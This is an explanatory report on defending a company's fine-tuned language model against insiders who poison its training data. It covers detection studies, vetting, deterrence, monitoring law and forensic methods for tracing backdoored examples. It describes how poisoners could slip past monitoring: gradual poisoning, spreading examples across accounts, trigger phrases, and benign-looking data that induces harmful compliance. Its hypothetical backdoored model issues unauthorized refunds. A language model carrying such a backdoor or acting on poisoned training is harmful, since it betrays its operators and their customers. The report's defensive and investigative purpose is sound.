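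Analysts do not have to find every malicious day, since one good lead can expose a person. In October 2012, the red team planted the activity of two groups of three employees who were stealing secrets to start a rival company. The planted actions made up about 0.5% of each person's activity that month. Young, Memory and colleagues report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that, in the best detector's ranking of roughly 150,000 user-days, the first malicious day from one group appeared 17th and the first from the other appeared 13th. But the researchers identified the best detector after seeing which user-days were malicious, and a different detector did best in most months.

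Goldberg, Young and colleagues combined many detectors into one ranking without using labels that identified the attacks. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017) reports a test of this ranking on 16 months of data containing 54 planted attacks. The ranking's monthly AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and was usually close to that of the month's best detector.

One of the specialized detectors looked for saboteurs. Young and colleagues describe its target as a technical employee who becomes openly hostile or withdraws from coworkers, then disrupts or destroys something. On the seven planted attacks that Goldberg and colleagues matched to this detector, its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95 and was below 0.70 on six. The combined ranking, which looked for anything unusual, scored higher on all seven, from 0.72 to 0.98.

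Goldberg and colleagues point out that PRODIGAL's true precision could not be measured because nobody knew whether the company's real employees included malicious insiders. Some apparent false alarms might therefore have been correct detections. Processing a month of data could also take about 20 days, which was a problem for anyone hoping to stop an attack.

Erola and colleagues also object that the results of planted attacks depend on how well the red team imitates real insiders. They ran the Oxford tool at three multinational companies without planting anything, so they had no list of real attacks to check the alerts against. They relied on the judgment of the companies' security analysts, who could not count the attacks that nobody noticed.

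### Simulated employees and easy scores

Most researchers have no access to a company's logs, so they use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, which contains the activity of simulated employees, some of them malicious. Kantchelian and colleagues criticize it because a program generated the innocent activity by random sampling. Real employees behave in more varied ways, so a detector may produce many more false alarms at a real company than it did on CERT.

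Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, built a harder dataset by having language-model agents act as the staff of three kinds of organization. They compared detectors by F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Existing detectors averaged 0.99 on the CERT dataset but 0.83 on the new one. Even 0.83 probably overstates how well they would work in practice, because attacks produced about a fifth of the log entries in the new dataset, far more than in any real company.

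In *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) tested a system that waits for several kinds of evidence before confirming an alert. On CERT records of 252 employees, it produced 6.3 false alerts a day, compared with 79.7 for a simpler system based on rules and thresholds. Recall fell from 100% to 81%, and precision rose from 33% to 58%.

That precision is higher than the 1.6% in the worked example, but the reported rates fit a group in which 70 of the 252 employees were malicious. The system would have flagged 57 of those 70 and 42 of the 182 innocent employees, a false-positive rate of 23%. At the hypothetical company, the same system would wrongly flag about 1,150 people, and its precision would be below 0.1%. Kausar and colleagues also incorrectly describe CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

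Waiting for more evidence also delays detection. In a separate simulation the team built, the average time to confirm an insider rose from about 20 steps to 53. A confirmed alert is of little help if the company has already trained its model on the poisoned data.

*Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery* (Cain and Beadles, 2026) reports strong results on CERT with a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary days and reproduces unusual ones poorly. The network treats whether someone did something separately from how often they did it. At some thresholds it caught attacks, which included sabotage as well as theft, without raising any false alarms. However, the test covered only employees who turn malicious at some point. That is a reasonable way to study when a person's behavior changes, but it leaves out employees who never turn malicious, who would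 make up nearly all of a real workforce.

### Language models as investigators

A language model can read messages, login records and file activity together, much as a human investigator would. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 simulated days at an invented company. A conventional program generated each day's events and language models only wrote the text, so the records could not contradict each other. Of the 2,904 records, 106 came from the activities of three insiders.

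Each model first looked for suspicious employees one week at a time, then read the full history of anyone it had flagged. All ten models identified both insiders that counted toward the main score, one disgruntled and one malicious. They differed much more in how often they flagged innocent people. Before the insiders did anything wrong, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, or about 2%, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81%. At the hypothetical company, even a 2% rate would mean flagging about 100 innocent employees.

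Eight of the models also flagged an employee whose account the malicious insider had used. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him, because the suspicious session came from a type of device he never used and took place while he was working normally on his own device. A company investigating poisoned edits would need to make similar checks, since a colleague or thief might have made the edits under a labeler's login.

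The third insider had carelessly put a password in some code. Flynt left him out of the main results because the first stage required at least two suspicious signals, and he produced only one. A labeler whose only unusual activity is the content of 50 answers could also fall below that threshold.

These results come from one invented company with two scored insiders. Newer models may reason better, but a larger test is needed to show whether they make few enough false accusations.

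### Using warning signs to make predictions

Some researchers want to combine computer records with what managers and colleagues know about a person. In the "critical pathway" model, personal vulnerabilities, stressful events and worrying behavior lead toward a harmful act, often after the employer has responded badly. The model resembles the account that Moore and colleagues drew from past sabotage cases.

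MITRE's *Our Approach* rejects using this model to make predictions, detect malicious insiders in advance or calculate risk scores. It says that the model did not come from scientific research and that nobody has validated it for these purposes.

Proponents of using psychological signs argue that technical data shows what someone did but not why, according to a review by Erola and colleagues. Studies of real cases repeatedly found disgruntlement and stress before attacks. Several teams therefore proposed combining computer activity with psychological or organizational information, and one used psychological profiles to filter out false alarms. A team that included Caputo of MITRE combined technical data with context such as a person's job and project.

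In the older sabotage cases, 80% of insiders had caused concern beforehand, which gives some support to behavioral monitoring. But suppose 10% of innocent employees also cause concern in a given year (an invented figure, since the study had no comparison group). Among 5,000 employees with one saboteur, about 500 innocent people would cause concern. Only about 0.16% of those flagged would be malicious, so prior concern would be nearly useless as a predictor.

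The earlier monitoring system might be more precise if it flagged only employees who both argue with colleagues and log in at strange hours. If the two signs were independent, only about 5 innocent people would show both, and precision would rise from 1.6% to 11%. Recall would fall from 80% to 64%, because the saboteur would also have to show both. But the signs may not be independent. An employee going through a divorce, for example, might show both for an innocent reason.

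MITRE itself recommends combining human, organizational, technical and physical evidence, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. A warning sign may help an investigator interpret an alert even if a company can't use it to identify suspects in advance.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how much data to collect. MITRE says that collecting more "creates the illusion that we are getting closer to a solution" and can make a company look like a surveillance organization. The PRODIGAL results suggest that more data can help. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 features that varied little and seemed unhelpful, the AUROC of their general detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793. But they tested on one month of data with mostly one kind of attack, and features that help find thieves copying files may not help find a poisoner.

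Sentiment analysis, which uses software to judge the emotional tone of writing, has similar supporters and critics. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) supports using language models to look for signs of insider risk in job reviews, and tests them on reviews written by people and by other models. Such a test can show whether a model recognizes hostile writing, but not whether the writer later harmed the company, which is what employers care about.

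MITRE says sentiment analysis still flags too much irrelevant text to find insiders well, though it may help establish intent once other evidence has raised suspicion. Flynt's simulation partly supports using this method. All ten models noticed the disgruntled employee's passive-aggressive messages, but two missed the malicious insider's change of tone because he had deliberately made his messages neutral.

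Text classifiers may also fail when a company's writing differs from their training data. Kausar and colleagues trained one on Enron emails to recognize suspicious messages. At its normal threshold, it flagged none of the 300 suspicious messages in an invented set of emails about running buildings and equipment. It worked well after further training on that kind of email.

### Whether the results carry over to poisoning

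MITRE's warning signs come from people searching for and collecting information, and most of PRODIGAL's planted attacks also involved taking something. A labeler can poison examples through her ordinary edits, so a system that counts files and logins has nothing unusual to detect.

Two features of Facade's design would also help her avoid detection. It relies on the assumption that a malicious insider behaves differently from others in the same role, and it discards suspicious events if enough people with similar coworkers do similar things around the same time. The second feature removes false alarms when a whole team starts a new project, but it would also remove an alarm about a labeler who was working on the same dataset as everyone around her.

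Monitoring should work better against people who have to do something outside their normal work. A storage administrator with no role in the project would stand out by opening the training set, and an engineer who suddenly began reading the filter's code or the release tests might too. Monitoring may also catch an outsider using a stolen password, since MITRE notes that such intruders do not behave like employees. For the same reason, catching them is poor evidence that monitoring can catch insiders.

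The closest test to poisoning is in the simulation by Kausar and colleagues, where one of five kinds of insider made small changes to system settings over several days to look like routine work. The monitoring system caught 84% of insiders across all five kinds. Poisoned fine-tuning data may be harder to detect, because settings usually have a correct value that software can check, whereas a company may accept many different answers to a customer's question.

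PRODIGAL's sabotage results are only slightly more relevant, because its saboteur detector looked for hostility and disruption, which a poisoner who wants lasting influence has reason to avoid.

### Monitoring edits to the dataset

The company could instead monitor the dataset's change log. Useful features might include how often a contributor edits other people's examples, works on topics outside her assignment, disagrees with a second labeler or introduces phrases nobody else uses. No published study appears to have tested this kind of monitoring against insiders poisoning fine-tuning data, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown.

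There is still a good reason to try it, because weak evidence about single examples can add up to strong evidence about a person. Suppose the 60 contributors each wrote about 333 of the 20,000 examples, and one of them wrote all 50 poisoned ones. The company runs a filter with a 1% false-positive rate and counts how many flags each person receives:

| Filter's recall | Average flags for the poisoner | Average flags for an honest contributor |
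|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 |
| 40% | 23 | 3 |

A filter with 40% recall would barely weaken the backdoor, but the poisoner's 23 flags would make her stand out clearly, and the company could then read everything she wrote. With 10% recall, she would get eight flags and be much harder to pick out, because about one of the 59 honest contributors would also get that many by chance. With 4% recall, the number of flags would be almost useless for identifying her.

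The calculation assumes that false flags are spread evenly across employees, but a specialist in rare complaints might receive 20 because her customers have unusual problems. The company should compare her with people who handle similar topics, though there may be only one or two of them. An insider could also spread the poisoned examples across several accounts. If she used five, each would contain 10 of them and receive about seven flags on average, even with 40% recall.

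Young and colleagues warn that insiders who adopt malicious habits gradually can make those habits look normal against a personal baseline. If a labeler has slipped in false answers since her first week, her baseline already includes them.

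## Insider-threat programs, deterrence and reporting by colleagues

An insider-threat program is meant to combine technical evidence, such as a change log showing that a labeler's edits have become unusual, with information the log would not contain, such as her telling a colleague that she wanted revenge for a lost promotion. Besides monitoring software, a program usually includes vetting, a way for staff to report concerns, a group that reviews cases, help for employees in difficulty and a procedure for people who leave. Martin and Mercer caution that many established personnel security practices have only limited evidence to support them.

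### Vetting before and after hiring

In their 2005 study of sabotage, Keeney and colleagues found that 30% of the insiders had an arrest record. Suppose 10% of innocent applicants also have one (an invented figure). If the hypothetical company had refused to hire anyone with an arrest record, it would have turned away about 500 innocent people for a 30% chance of excluding its one saboteur. Checks at hiring also come too early for most known insiders, who, according to Martin and Mercer, turned harmful only after they joined.

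Continuous vetting automatically repeats the checks throughout a person's employment by searching records of debts, arrests and court judgments. In a report for the research organization RAND, *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) reviewed the US government's trials of this approach on people with security clearances. In one trial, the Army checked a random sample of 4,000 cleared personnel, revoked the clearances of 35 and put conditions on another 18. The search found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debt that nobody had reported.

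In another trial, at the Department of Homeland Security, 4.3% of the 6,395 people who went through continuous vetting had an issue of concern. At that rate, the hypothetical company would need to look into about 215 employees, including two or three of the 60 who can alter the training set. Debt may make a labeler easier for a competitor to bribe, but most people in debt never take a bribe. The trials measured how well vetting finds such issues, and the published results do not show whether people with these issues were more likely to cause harm. Luckey and colleagues say that most of the results remain unpublished.

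They also repeat a reported "detection accuracy rate of 95 percent" for a Defense Department model that scores people's risk. If accuracy here means the share of people classified correctly, a model that flagged nobody would be 99.98% accurate in a workforce with one malicious person among 5,000.

Continuous vetting is cheap. Vendors quoted RAND prices of $0.20 to $5 per person per month, or $144 to $3,600 a year for the 60 people with access. These prices exclude the detailed report on each person flagged, which costs $15 to $30, and the staff time to read it.

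### What colleagues hear

Colleagues sometimes learn of a plan that is not recorded in any database. In 31% of cases in the 2005 study, someone else knew what the insider was planning or doing. That person was a coworker in 64% of those cases, a friend in 21% and a relative in 14%, although these percentages are based on only about 14 incidents. A fifth of all the insiders made a direct threat. All of them made it to someone other than the target, and only one also threatened the target directly, so a manager may be the last to learn of a threat.

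One support technician told his employer in writing that he would do a task he disliked "with very little effort and no attention to detail." He later resigned, and the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he deleted the company's billing system using fake accounts he had set up. He had already written to a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company.

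Even perfect reporting would have revealed at most 31% of these insiders' plans, and someone poisoning data for money has good reason to tell nobody. Colleagues on a data team can still notice suspicious behavior without being told of a plan. A labeler might press a reviewer to approve a batch without reading it, ask to borrow a login, or keep undoing other people's corrections to an example. Staff are more likely to report such behavior if the company has told them it matters.

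Coworkers also need somewhere to report their concerns. Luckey and colleagues found that the US government had no central office to take anonymous reports from coworkers, relatives or neighbors, and they recommended creating one. People can use an anonymous channel to act on a grudge, so a report should prompt a check of the data and logs but never count as proof by itself.

### Reviewing a case

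Suppose a reviewer at the hypothetical company reports that a labeler urged her to approve 40 examples without reading them. The personnel department knows that the labeler recently lost a promotion, and the security team knows that the labeler's account logged in from a new laptop. Each fact is ordinary, and each department would probably ignore the one it knew. A case review brings all three facts to one small group, which can hold back the 40 examples, have someone outside the team read those examples, and find out who issued the laptop. Legal staff in the group can explain what evidence the company may collect. If the group finds that the examples are fine and the labeler was rushing to meet a quota, it can close the case and have someone review the quota.

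Large institutions often lack such a group. *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (Federal Reserve OIG, July 2026), an audit by the US central bank's inspector general, described four separate programs at the Board of Governors. They shared little information, none had its own budget, and no single official oversaw them all. One had the equivalent of about a third of a full-time employee. The Board also had no formal due process for people it identified as potential threats.

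The auditors also found that the Board's rules missed many employees with access to sensitive information. The Board required reports of foreign travel only from staff with security clearances, about 12% of the workforce. But 39% of staff could see sensitive information about interest-rate decisions, and 56% could see confidential information about bank supervision. A company can make the same mistake by vetting its executives and system administrators but not the labelers who write its training data.

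The auditors compared the Board with published leading practices, with another regulator and with its own recent incidents. One employee, since retired, began passing sensitive information to Chinese intelligence operatives in 2017. The case is evidence that the threat is real, though not that a central program would have stopped it. The Board agreed to all nine recommendations and plans to set up a central group by the end of 2026.

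### Controlled departures

Luckey and colleagues recommend closer monitoring in the 30 days before and after someone leaves. That window comes partly from research on employees who stole intellectual property, and a poisoner could act much earlier. Still, rereading a departing labeler's recent work takes little time. If she wrote her 333 examples evenly over six months, about 55 would date from the last month, and reading them would take an hour.

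Departure procedures tend to break down when many people leave at once. About 22,000 employees left the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) between April and July 2025. MeriTalk (2026) reports that government auditors found 1,308 pieces of their equipment, 4% of the total, still listed as unreturned that November. The IRS later located 714 of them. The auditors also found gaps in access controls and audit logs. A company that ends a contract with a labeling agency faces a smaller version of this problem because it has to close dozens of accounts on the same day.

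How a company treats departing employees may also matter, since losing a job set off so many of the 2005 attacks. A company can cut off a dismissed engineer's access immediately and still explain the decision, pay what it owes and give her someone to call about a disputed payment.

### Counting activity is easier than counting harm

In an informal survey by INSA, an association of intelligence and security professionals, only 32% of respondents said they could determine how effective their insider-threat program was (*Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs*, 2022). More than half said they were working on it.

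They have no shortage of numbers to report. Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, lists dozens, including the share of computers under monitoring, the share of required controls in place, cases opened and the time taken to close them. Most of these measure activity or compliance, and many can move in the same direction whether a program is succeeding or failing:

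| What rises | A good reason | A bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff | People trust the channel | Colleagues are settling scores |
| Cases opened | Reviewers notice more | Software raises more false alarms |
| Incidents found | Detection has improved | Sabotage has increased |
| Cases closed quickly | Investigators are efficient | Investigators skip checks |

The slides also include measures more directly related to harm, such as losses prevented and a fall in incidents over time. But a fall in known incidents is also ambiguous. If a program halves incidents from 20 to 10 and raises the share that the company detects from 20% to 60%, known incidents rise from 4 to 6 and the program looks like a failure.

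Official statistics can be unreliable even when they count something simple. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, found that 63% of 305 statistics produced from seven agencies' data for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the statistics on the speed of the clearance process, which officials watched most closely, 86% were inaccurate, mostly because of one repeated calculation error. Officials at the intelligence director's office, which oversees the process, said they used the data to assess progress only on speed. Their broader goal of maintaining a trusted workforce was too vague to measure progress toward.

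The RAND trials tested whether vetting finds debts and arrests, the Federal Reserve audit examined whether an organization followed accepted practice, and the GAO report examined whether an organization's records were accurate. None of them measured whether insiders did less damage.

### Estimating what a program prevents

INSA concedes that metrics cannot prove how many incidents a program prevented. An employee who considers poisoning the data and decides against it leaves no record. Sabotage is also rare, which makes a program's effect harder to prove. If a company of 5,000 with no program can expect one serious incident every ten years, it still has a 90% chance of getting through any given year without one.

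Comparing companies that have a program with companies that don't would help, but researchers would need roughly 470 of each, observed for a year. That would give them an 80% chance of detecting that the program halves a company's rate of incidents from one in ten years to one in twenty. They would also have to detect incidents equally well in both groups.

A single company can instead measure events that happen often. It could introduce the program in half of its data teams, chosen at random, and compare the two halves on the number of shared logins, accounts left open after departures and approvals given within seconds. A simple before-and-after count would be misleading. INSA illustrates its advice with an invented company that sees a jump in attempts to connect forbidden storage devices, retrains its staff and then records a 25% drop. In a real company, such a drop could be partly chance,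 because a number that has just jumped often falls back by itself.

Seeded tests measure detection directly. Managers could have someone ask 20 reviewers to approve a batch without reading it, then count how many report the request and how long the case group takes to respond. If 7 report it, the reporting rate is 35%, with a plausible range of about 15% to 59%. The company should tell staff about the tests in advance and should not punish those who fail, or staff may learn to distrust every request from a colleague.

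The seeded cases must also resemble real ones. In *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, Greitzer and Ferryman describe an attempt to identify dangerous personalities from word choice. Researchers took emails from 167 people and added writing by six notorious figures, including the spy Aldrich Ames, Adolf Hitler and Benedict Arnold, an American general who changed sides in 1780. The software ranked all six at the top for neuroticism. But Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the added texts differed from the emails in format and era, which could have made them stand out whatever their writers' personalities.

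Where two independent methods search the same group, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both missed:

missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In one of the trials that RAND reviewed, automated checks found 35 cases that a traditional investigation missed, and the investigation found 23 that the automated checks missed. If both had also found the same 100 cases (an invented figure), an estimated 8 or so (35 × 23 ÷ 100) would have escaped both. A company could apply the same formula to poisoned examples that a filter and a human reviewer find separately. The estimate will be too low if the same careful disguise works against both.

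### Whether fear of punishment stops anyone

A program might also prevent sabotage by deterring it. An employee who is thinking about poisoning the data might weigh the chance that the company notices, the chance that it traces the poison to her, and the chance that it then does something about it:

perceived chance of punishment = detection × attribution × consequences

Suppose an insider works through a shared account and estimates a 30% chance that her poisoning is detected, a 10% chance that it is then traced to her, and an 80% chance that she is punished if it is. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of punishment. If the company gives everyone a separate login and she raises her estimate of attribution to 90%, the chance of punishment rises to about 22%, without better detection or a harsher penalty. The change deters her only if she knows about it. The company can tell staff that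 every edit carries its author's name and that someone rereads random samples, while keeping the details of its filters secret.

The 2005 study offers mixed evidence on deterrence. Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of the insiders did not consider how severe the consequences of their actions could be. This seems to count against deterrence, because threatening longer prison sentences won't stop people who never think about prison. But three-quarters of the same insiders tried to hide their identity or their actions, so many of them apparently did think about getting caught. The researchers interviewed only one of the insiders, so they had to judge what the rest were thinking from files and other people's accounts.

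More importantly, a study of saboteurs leaves out everyone who was deterred. In a hypothetical group of 500 employees who are tempted to sabotage their employers, 400 think about the punishment, which stops 382 of them, and the other 100 go ahead without thinking about it. Researchers who studied the 118 saboteurs would find that 85% had not considered the consequences, even though deterrence had stopped more than three-quarters of the people who were tempted. The 85% figure is good evidence that some people can't be deterred, but it can't show how many others are deterred.

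Deterrence may work better against the poisoners who are hardest to detect. An employee who takes a supplier's money to bias a model has time to plan and something to lose, unlike someone who attacks the network on the day he is suspended. But the bribed employee may correctly judge that a few dozen slanted answers in the training data would be hard to notice and even harder to prove deliberate.

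### Support, surveillance and resentment

Moore and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon argued in a 2016 report that positive incentives have a critical role in reducing insider threats. This is consistent with older sabotage cases, in which sanctions sometimes deepened a grievance. For a data team, positive incentives could include support such as a fair way to dispute a quality score, a manager who answers complaints about quotas, or confidential help with debt or illness. However, no controlled experiment appears to have tested whether such support reduces sabotage. Support may reduce sabotage by making employees more content, or well-run companies may simply have both more support and less sabotage.

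*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 70 independent samples. Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10) and slightly higher stress (r = 0.11), where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no relationship. If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that a random monitored employee was less satisfied than a random unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

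Some studies also link monitoring to misconduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Rule-breaking may also lead employers to monitor people, so the team ran an experiment as well. They gave 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their conduct, and that fair treatment weakens the effect.

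Research on theft in restaurants suggests the opposite. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners adopted theft-monitoring software at different times, and compared those that had it with those that did not have it yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior. The results may differ partly because the software searched sales records for a specific kind of theft, whereas general surveillance covers everything an employee does. Cheating on a task is also different from stealing from a till, and sabotage is different from both.

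Whether monitoring makes a company safer depends on how well it works. If it stops 80% of would-be poisoners, the company is safer unless monitoring also makes them five times as common. But if it stops only 5%, because most poisoned edits look like normal work, a rise of little more than 5% in the number of would-be poisoners would cancel the benefit. The Software Engineering Institute warns that false alarms can also alienate employees and make the threat worse.

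Explaining the reasons for surveillance may not make it much more acceptable to employees. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarizes research by Holt and colleagues in which people saw companies with heavy monitoring as less ethical, and the most common justifications did not change their minds. Monitoring edits to the dataset, rather than everything labelers type or browse, would collect less personal information and produce evidence more relevant to poisoning.

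### Legal limits on monitoring

European law restricts monitoring more than US law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must tell staff about it and may collect only what the purpose requires. Employees' consent is rarely a valid basis, because they can't easily refuse. Employers must usually assess the risks in writing before they start intrusive, systematic monitoring. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff.

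The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover judging the mood of ordinary written messages, but data-protection law still applies to that.

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but has broad exceptions, including one for consent. Employers usually get consent by having staff sign a policy. Hillstead's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* lists Connecticut, Delaware and New York among the states that require employers to disclose monitoring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer that buys background reports to get each person's written permission and to show the person the report before acting on it. These requirements make it harder for a private company to copy the government's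 continuous vetting.

Federal labor law also protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with one another. If a program treats complaints about pay as a warning sign and managers punish employees who complain, the company may break the law. The punishment would also discourage the conversations in which colleagues hear about grievances.

### Protecting people who report, including contractors

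A program meant to catch insiders can also harm employees who expose wrongdoing. Suppose a labeler finds 50 false answers that her manager approved, argues with the manager about them, and copies them to show someone else. Monitoring software would show only that an employee copied training data after an argument with her boss. INSA lists interference with legitimate whistleblowing among the unintended consequences that programs should watch for. The case group should therefore check whether a suspect has recently raised a concern, and exclude anyone named in that concern from deciding the case.

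The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a confidential internal channel and bans retaliation. It also covers contractors and former staff, but it only protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas. In the US, separate laws protect reports on particular subjects, such as fraud at public companies. Someone who reports a colleague for poisoning a customer-service model might not be covered by any of these laws, so the company should promise protection in its own policy and contracts.

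Contract labelers most need a promise that they won't be punished for reporting a colleague, but they are the least likely to get one. Martin and Mercer observe that the people who fine-tune models for technology companies are often poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown to those companies. The labeling agency vets them, sees their grievances and decides who gets more work. If a labeler reports a colleague to the agency, the agency may have a reason to hide the problem from its client. The client could let agency workers report directly to its own insider-threat team and include a contract term that forbids the agency from cutting the hours of anyone who does.

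## Tracing poisoned data and repairing the model

An investigation usually starts with one strange output. Suppose an employee at the hypothetical company notices that the model has drafted a full refund for a three-year-old order, although company policy allows refunds only within 30 days. The draft could be an ordinary mistake or the first visible effect of 50 poisoned examples that every earlier check missed.

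### Saving the evidence and limiting the harm

Besides a screenshot of the draft, someone needs to save the customer's exact message, the standing instructions the model received, any documents or memory it read, the generation settings and any tool calls. The team should also copy the weights, dataset and logs to storage that nobody on the data team can change, and pause any job that deletes old versions. This has to happen before any repair, because retraining over the old files destroys the evidence.

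The team then tries to reproduce the fault on an isolated copy of the model. If the model grants the refund in 85 of 100 attempts with a certain odd phrase in the message, and in none of 100 without it, the cause is far more likely to be a backdoor than a random error.

The cause may still lie outside the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a dormant instruction in an agent's memory, a stored document or a plugin can cause the same actions as a learned backdoor. Investigators can remove these one at a time and resend the message after each removal. If removing a document stops the refunds, retraining the model will not fix the problem.

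Meanwhile, the company has to protect its customers. If the model only drafts replies, an employee can approve each one. If an agent can issue refunds itself, the company should revoke that permission immediately. Blocking the trigger phrase stops only that trigger, and announcing it warns the poisoner. The previous release may contain the same backdoor, so the base model with written instructions is often a safer substitute, if it behaves normally on the same messages.

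### Identifying the training version

Investigators can use the hash of the running weights to find the signed record of the training run, which lists the dataset and base model. If the hash is not on the approved list, someone may have swapped the model, and investigators should check the release process before the data. If the base model also grants the refund, the problem may already have been in the base model when the company downloaded it.

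Comparing releases can narrow the search. If the problem appears in the seventh release but not the sixth, and 1,400 examples changed between them, investigators can start with those 1,400 instead of all 20,000.

They should not stop there, because an insider may have added the poison gradually. Suppose he added 10 examples to each of five versions. The equation from Souly and colleagues predicts that the backdoor would rarely work in the first version but would usually work by the third. Investigators who examined only the changes to the version where the fault became obvious would find 10 of the 50 poisoned examples.

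### Finding the responsible examples

If the investigators know the trigger phrase, they can search the dataset for it in seconds. A search fails if the trigger is a situation or if the poisoned examples share no wording. Influence methods, also called training-data attribution, can help in those cases because the investigators now have a bad output to start from.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early method for models that classify images or detect malware. It eliminates innocent data step by step:

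1. Estimate how forgetting each training example would change the model's weights.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to those changes.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, by training it to have no preferred answer on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the fault. If it is at least as confident in the bad answer as the original was, clear that cluster.
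5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until no cluster can be cleared.

Judging by the reported losses in one image test, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. Making the model forget a cluster of clean training data raised that probability to about 98%, while making it forget a poisoned cluster cut it to about 0.1%.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The team also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked and added misleading data. In one such test, precision fell to about 94%, but the attack worked only 21% of the time. None of the tests involved a language model, and in several of them 10% of the training data was poisoned.

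Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built a method for language models called RepT. It gives each example a signature and looks for training examples whose signatures resemble that of the bad output:

1. Choose the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before it.
2. For each training example, record the representation at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the question.
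3. Calculate how that layer's representation would have to change to make the first word of the answer more likely.
4. Join the two lists of numbers into one signature, and make a signature for the bad output in the same way.
5. Rank the training examples by how closely their signatures point in the same direction as the bad output's.

The team fine-tuned three models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of which carried a backdoor. Given a triggered prompt and the bad reply, RepT ranked the training examples, and on average at least 99.7% of its top 250 were poisoned. For six older methods that use gradients of the weights, and a variant of one of them, the share was 4% to 8%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

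RepT was slightly less accurate on planted factual errors, which are more like a false refund deadline. When 100 of 1,000 examples contained false answers, they made up 88% to 98% of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest.

If the backdoor result carried over to the hypothetical company, investigators would find nearly all 50 poisoned examples, along with about one to three clean ones. However, every poisoned prompt in the backdoor test began with "TY", so a text search would also have found them. The proportion of poisoned examples in the test data was 20 times the company's.

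Attribution is harder when the training examples look nothing like the bad output. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 secure ones with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in one model but only 60.4% in another, where 50% would be chance. At those rates, an average poisoned example at the hypothetical company would rank below roughly 2,700 clean ones with the first model or 7,900 with the second. The team processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips, which is fast enough for a first pass, but people would still have a long list to read.

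Investigators can check suspect training examples by training a new model without them. If this stops the refunds and removing the same number of random examples does not, the suspect examples probably caused the fault.

Training a model on the suspect examples alone is a less reliable test. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to teach a backdoor by itself, yet teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In the paper's toy model, the clean examples made it clear that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones. An investigator who tested the 50 suspects alone might therefore wrongly clear them.

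### From an account to a person

Suppose 46 of the 50 examples were logged under one labeler's account. This is good evidence that the examples came from her account, but someone else may have been using it. Investigators need to check the login's device and her other activity, as in Flynt's simulation, and also find out who could reset her password or write to the dataset under her name.

If she did write the examples, she may not have known that they were false. She might have copied an outdated policy page, followed guidelines that somebody else had altered, or accepted a language model's suggestions. Old versions of the page and guidelines, and the work of other labelers who used them, can help settle this. If several colleagues made the same error, a faulty source is a better explanation than intent. Finding the odd phrase only in her false refund examples, and a record of her rewording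 rejected examples until they passed, would suggest intent.

An attribution score cannot establish that the person who wrote an example intended harm, because harmless data can cause harmful behavior. Reddy and colleagues describe earlier work by He and colleagues, who picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Many were lists or math questions. After fine-tuning on these examples, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

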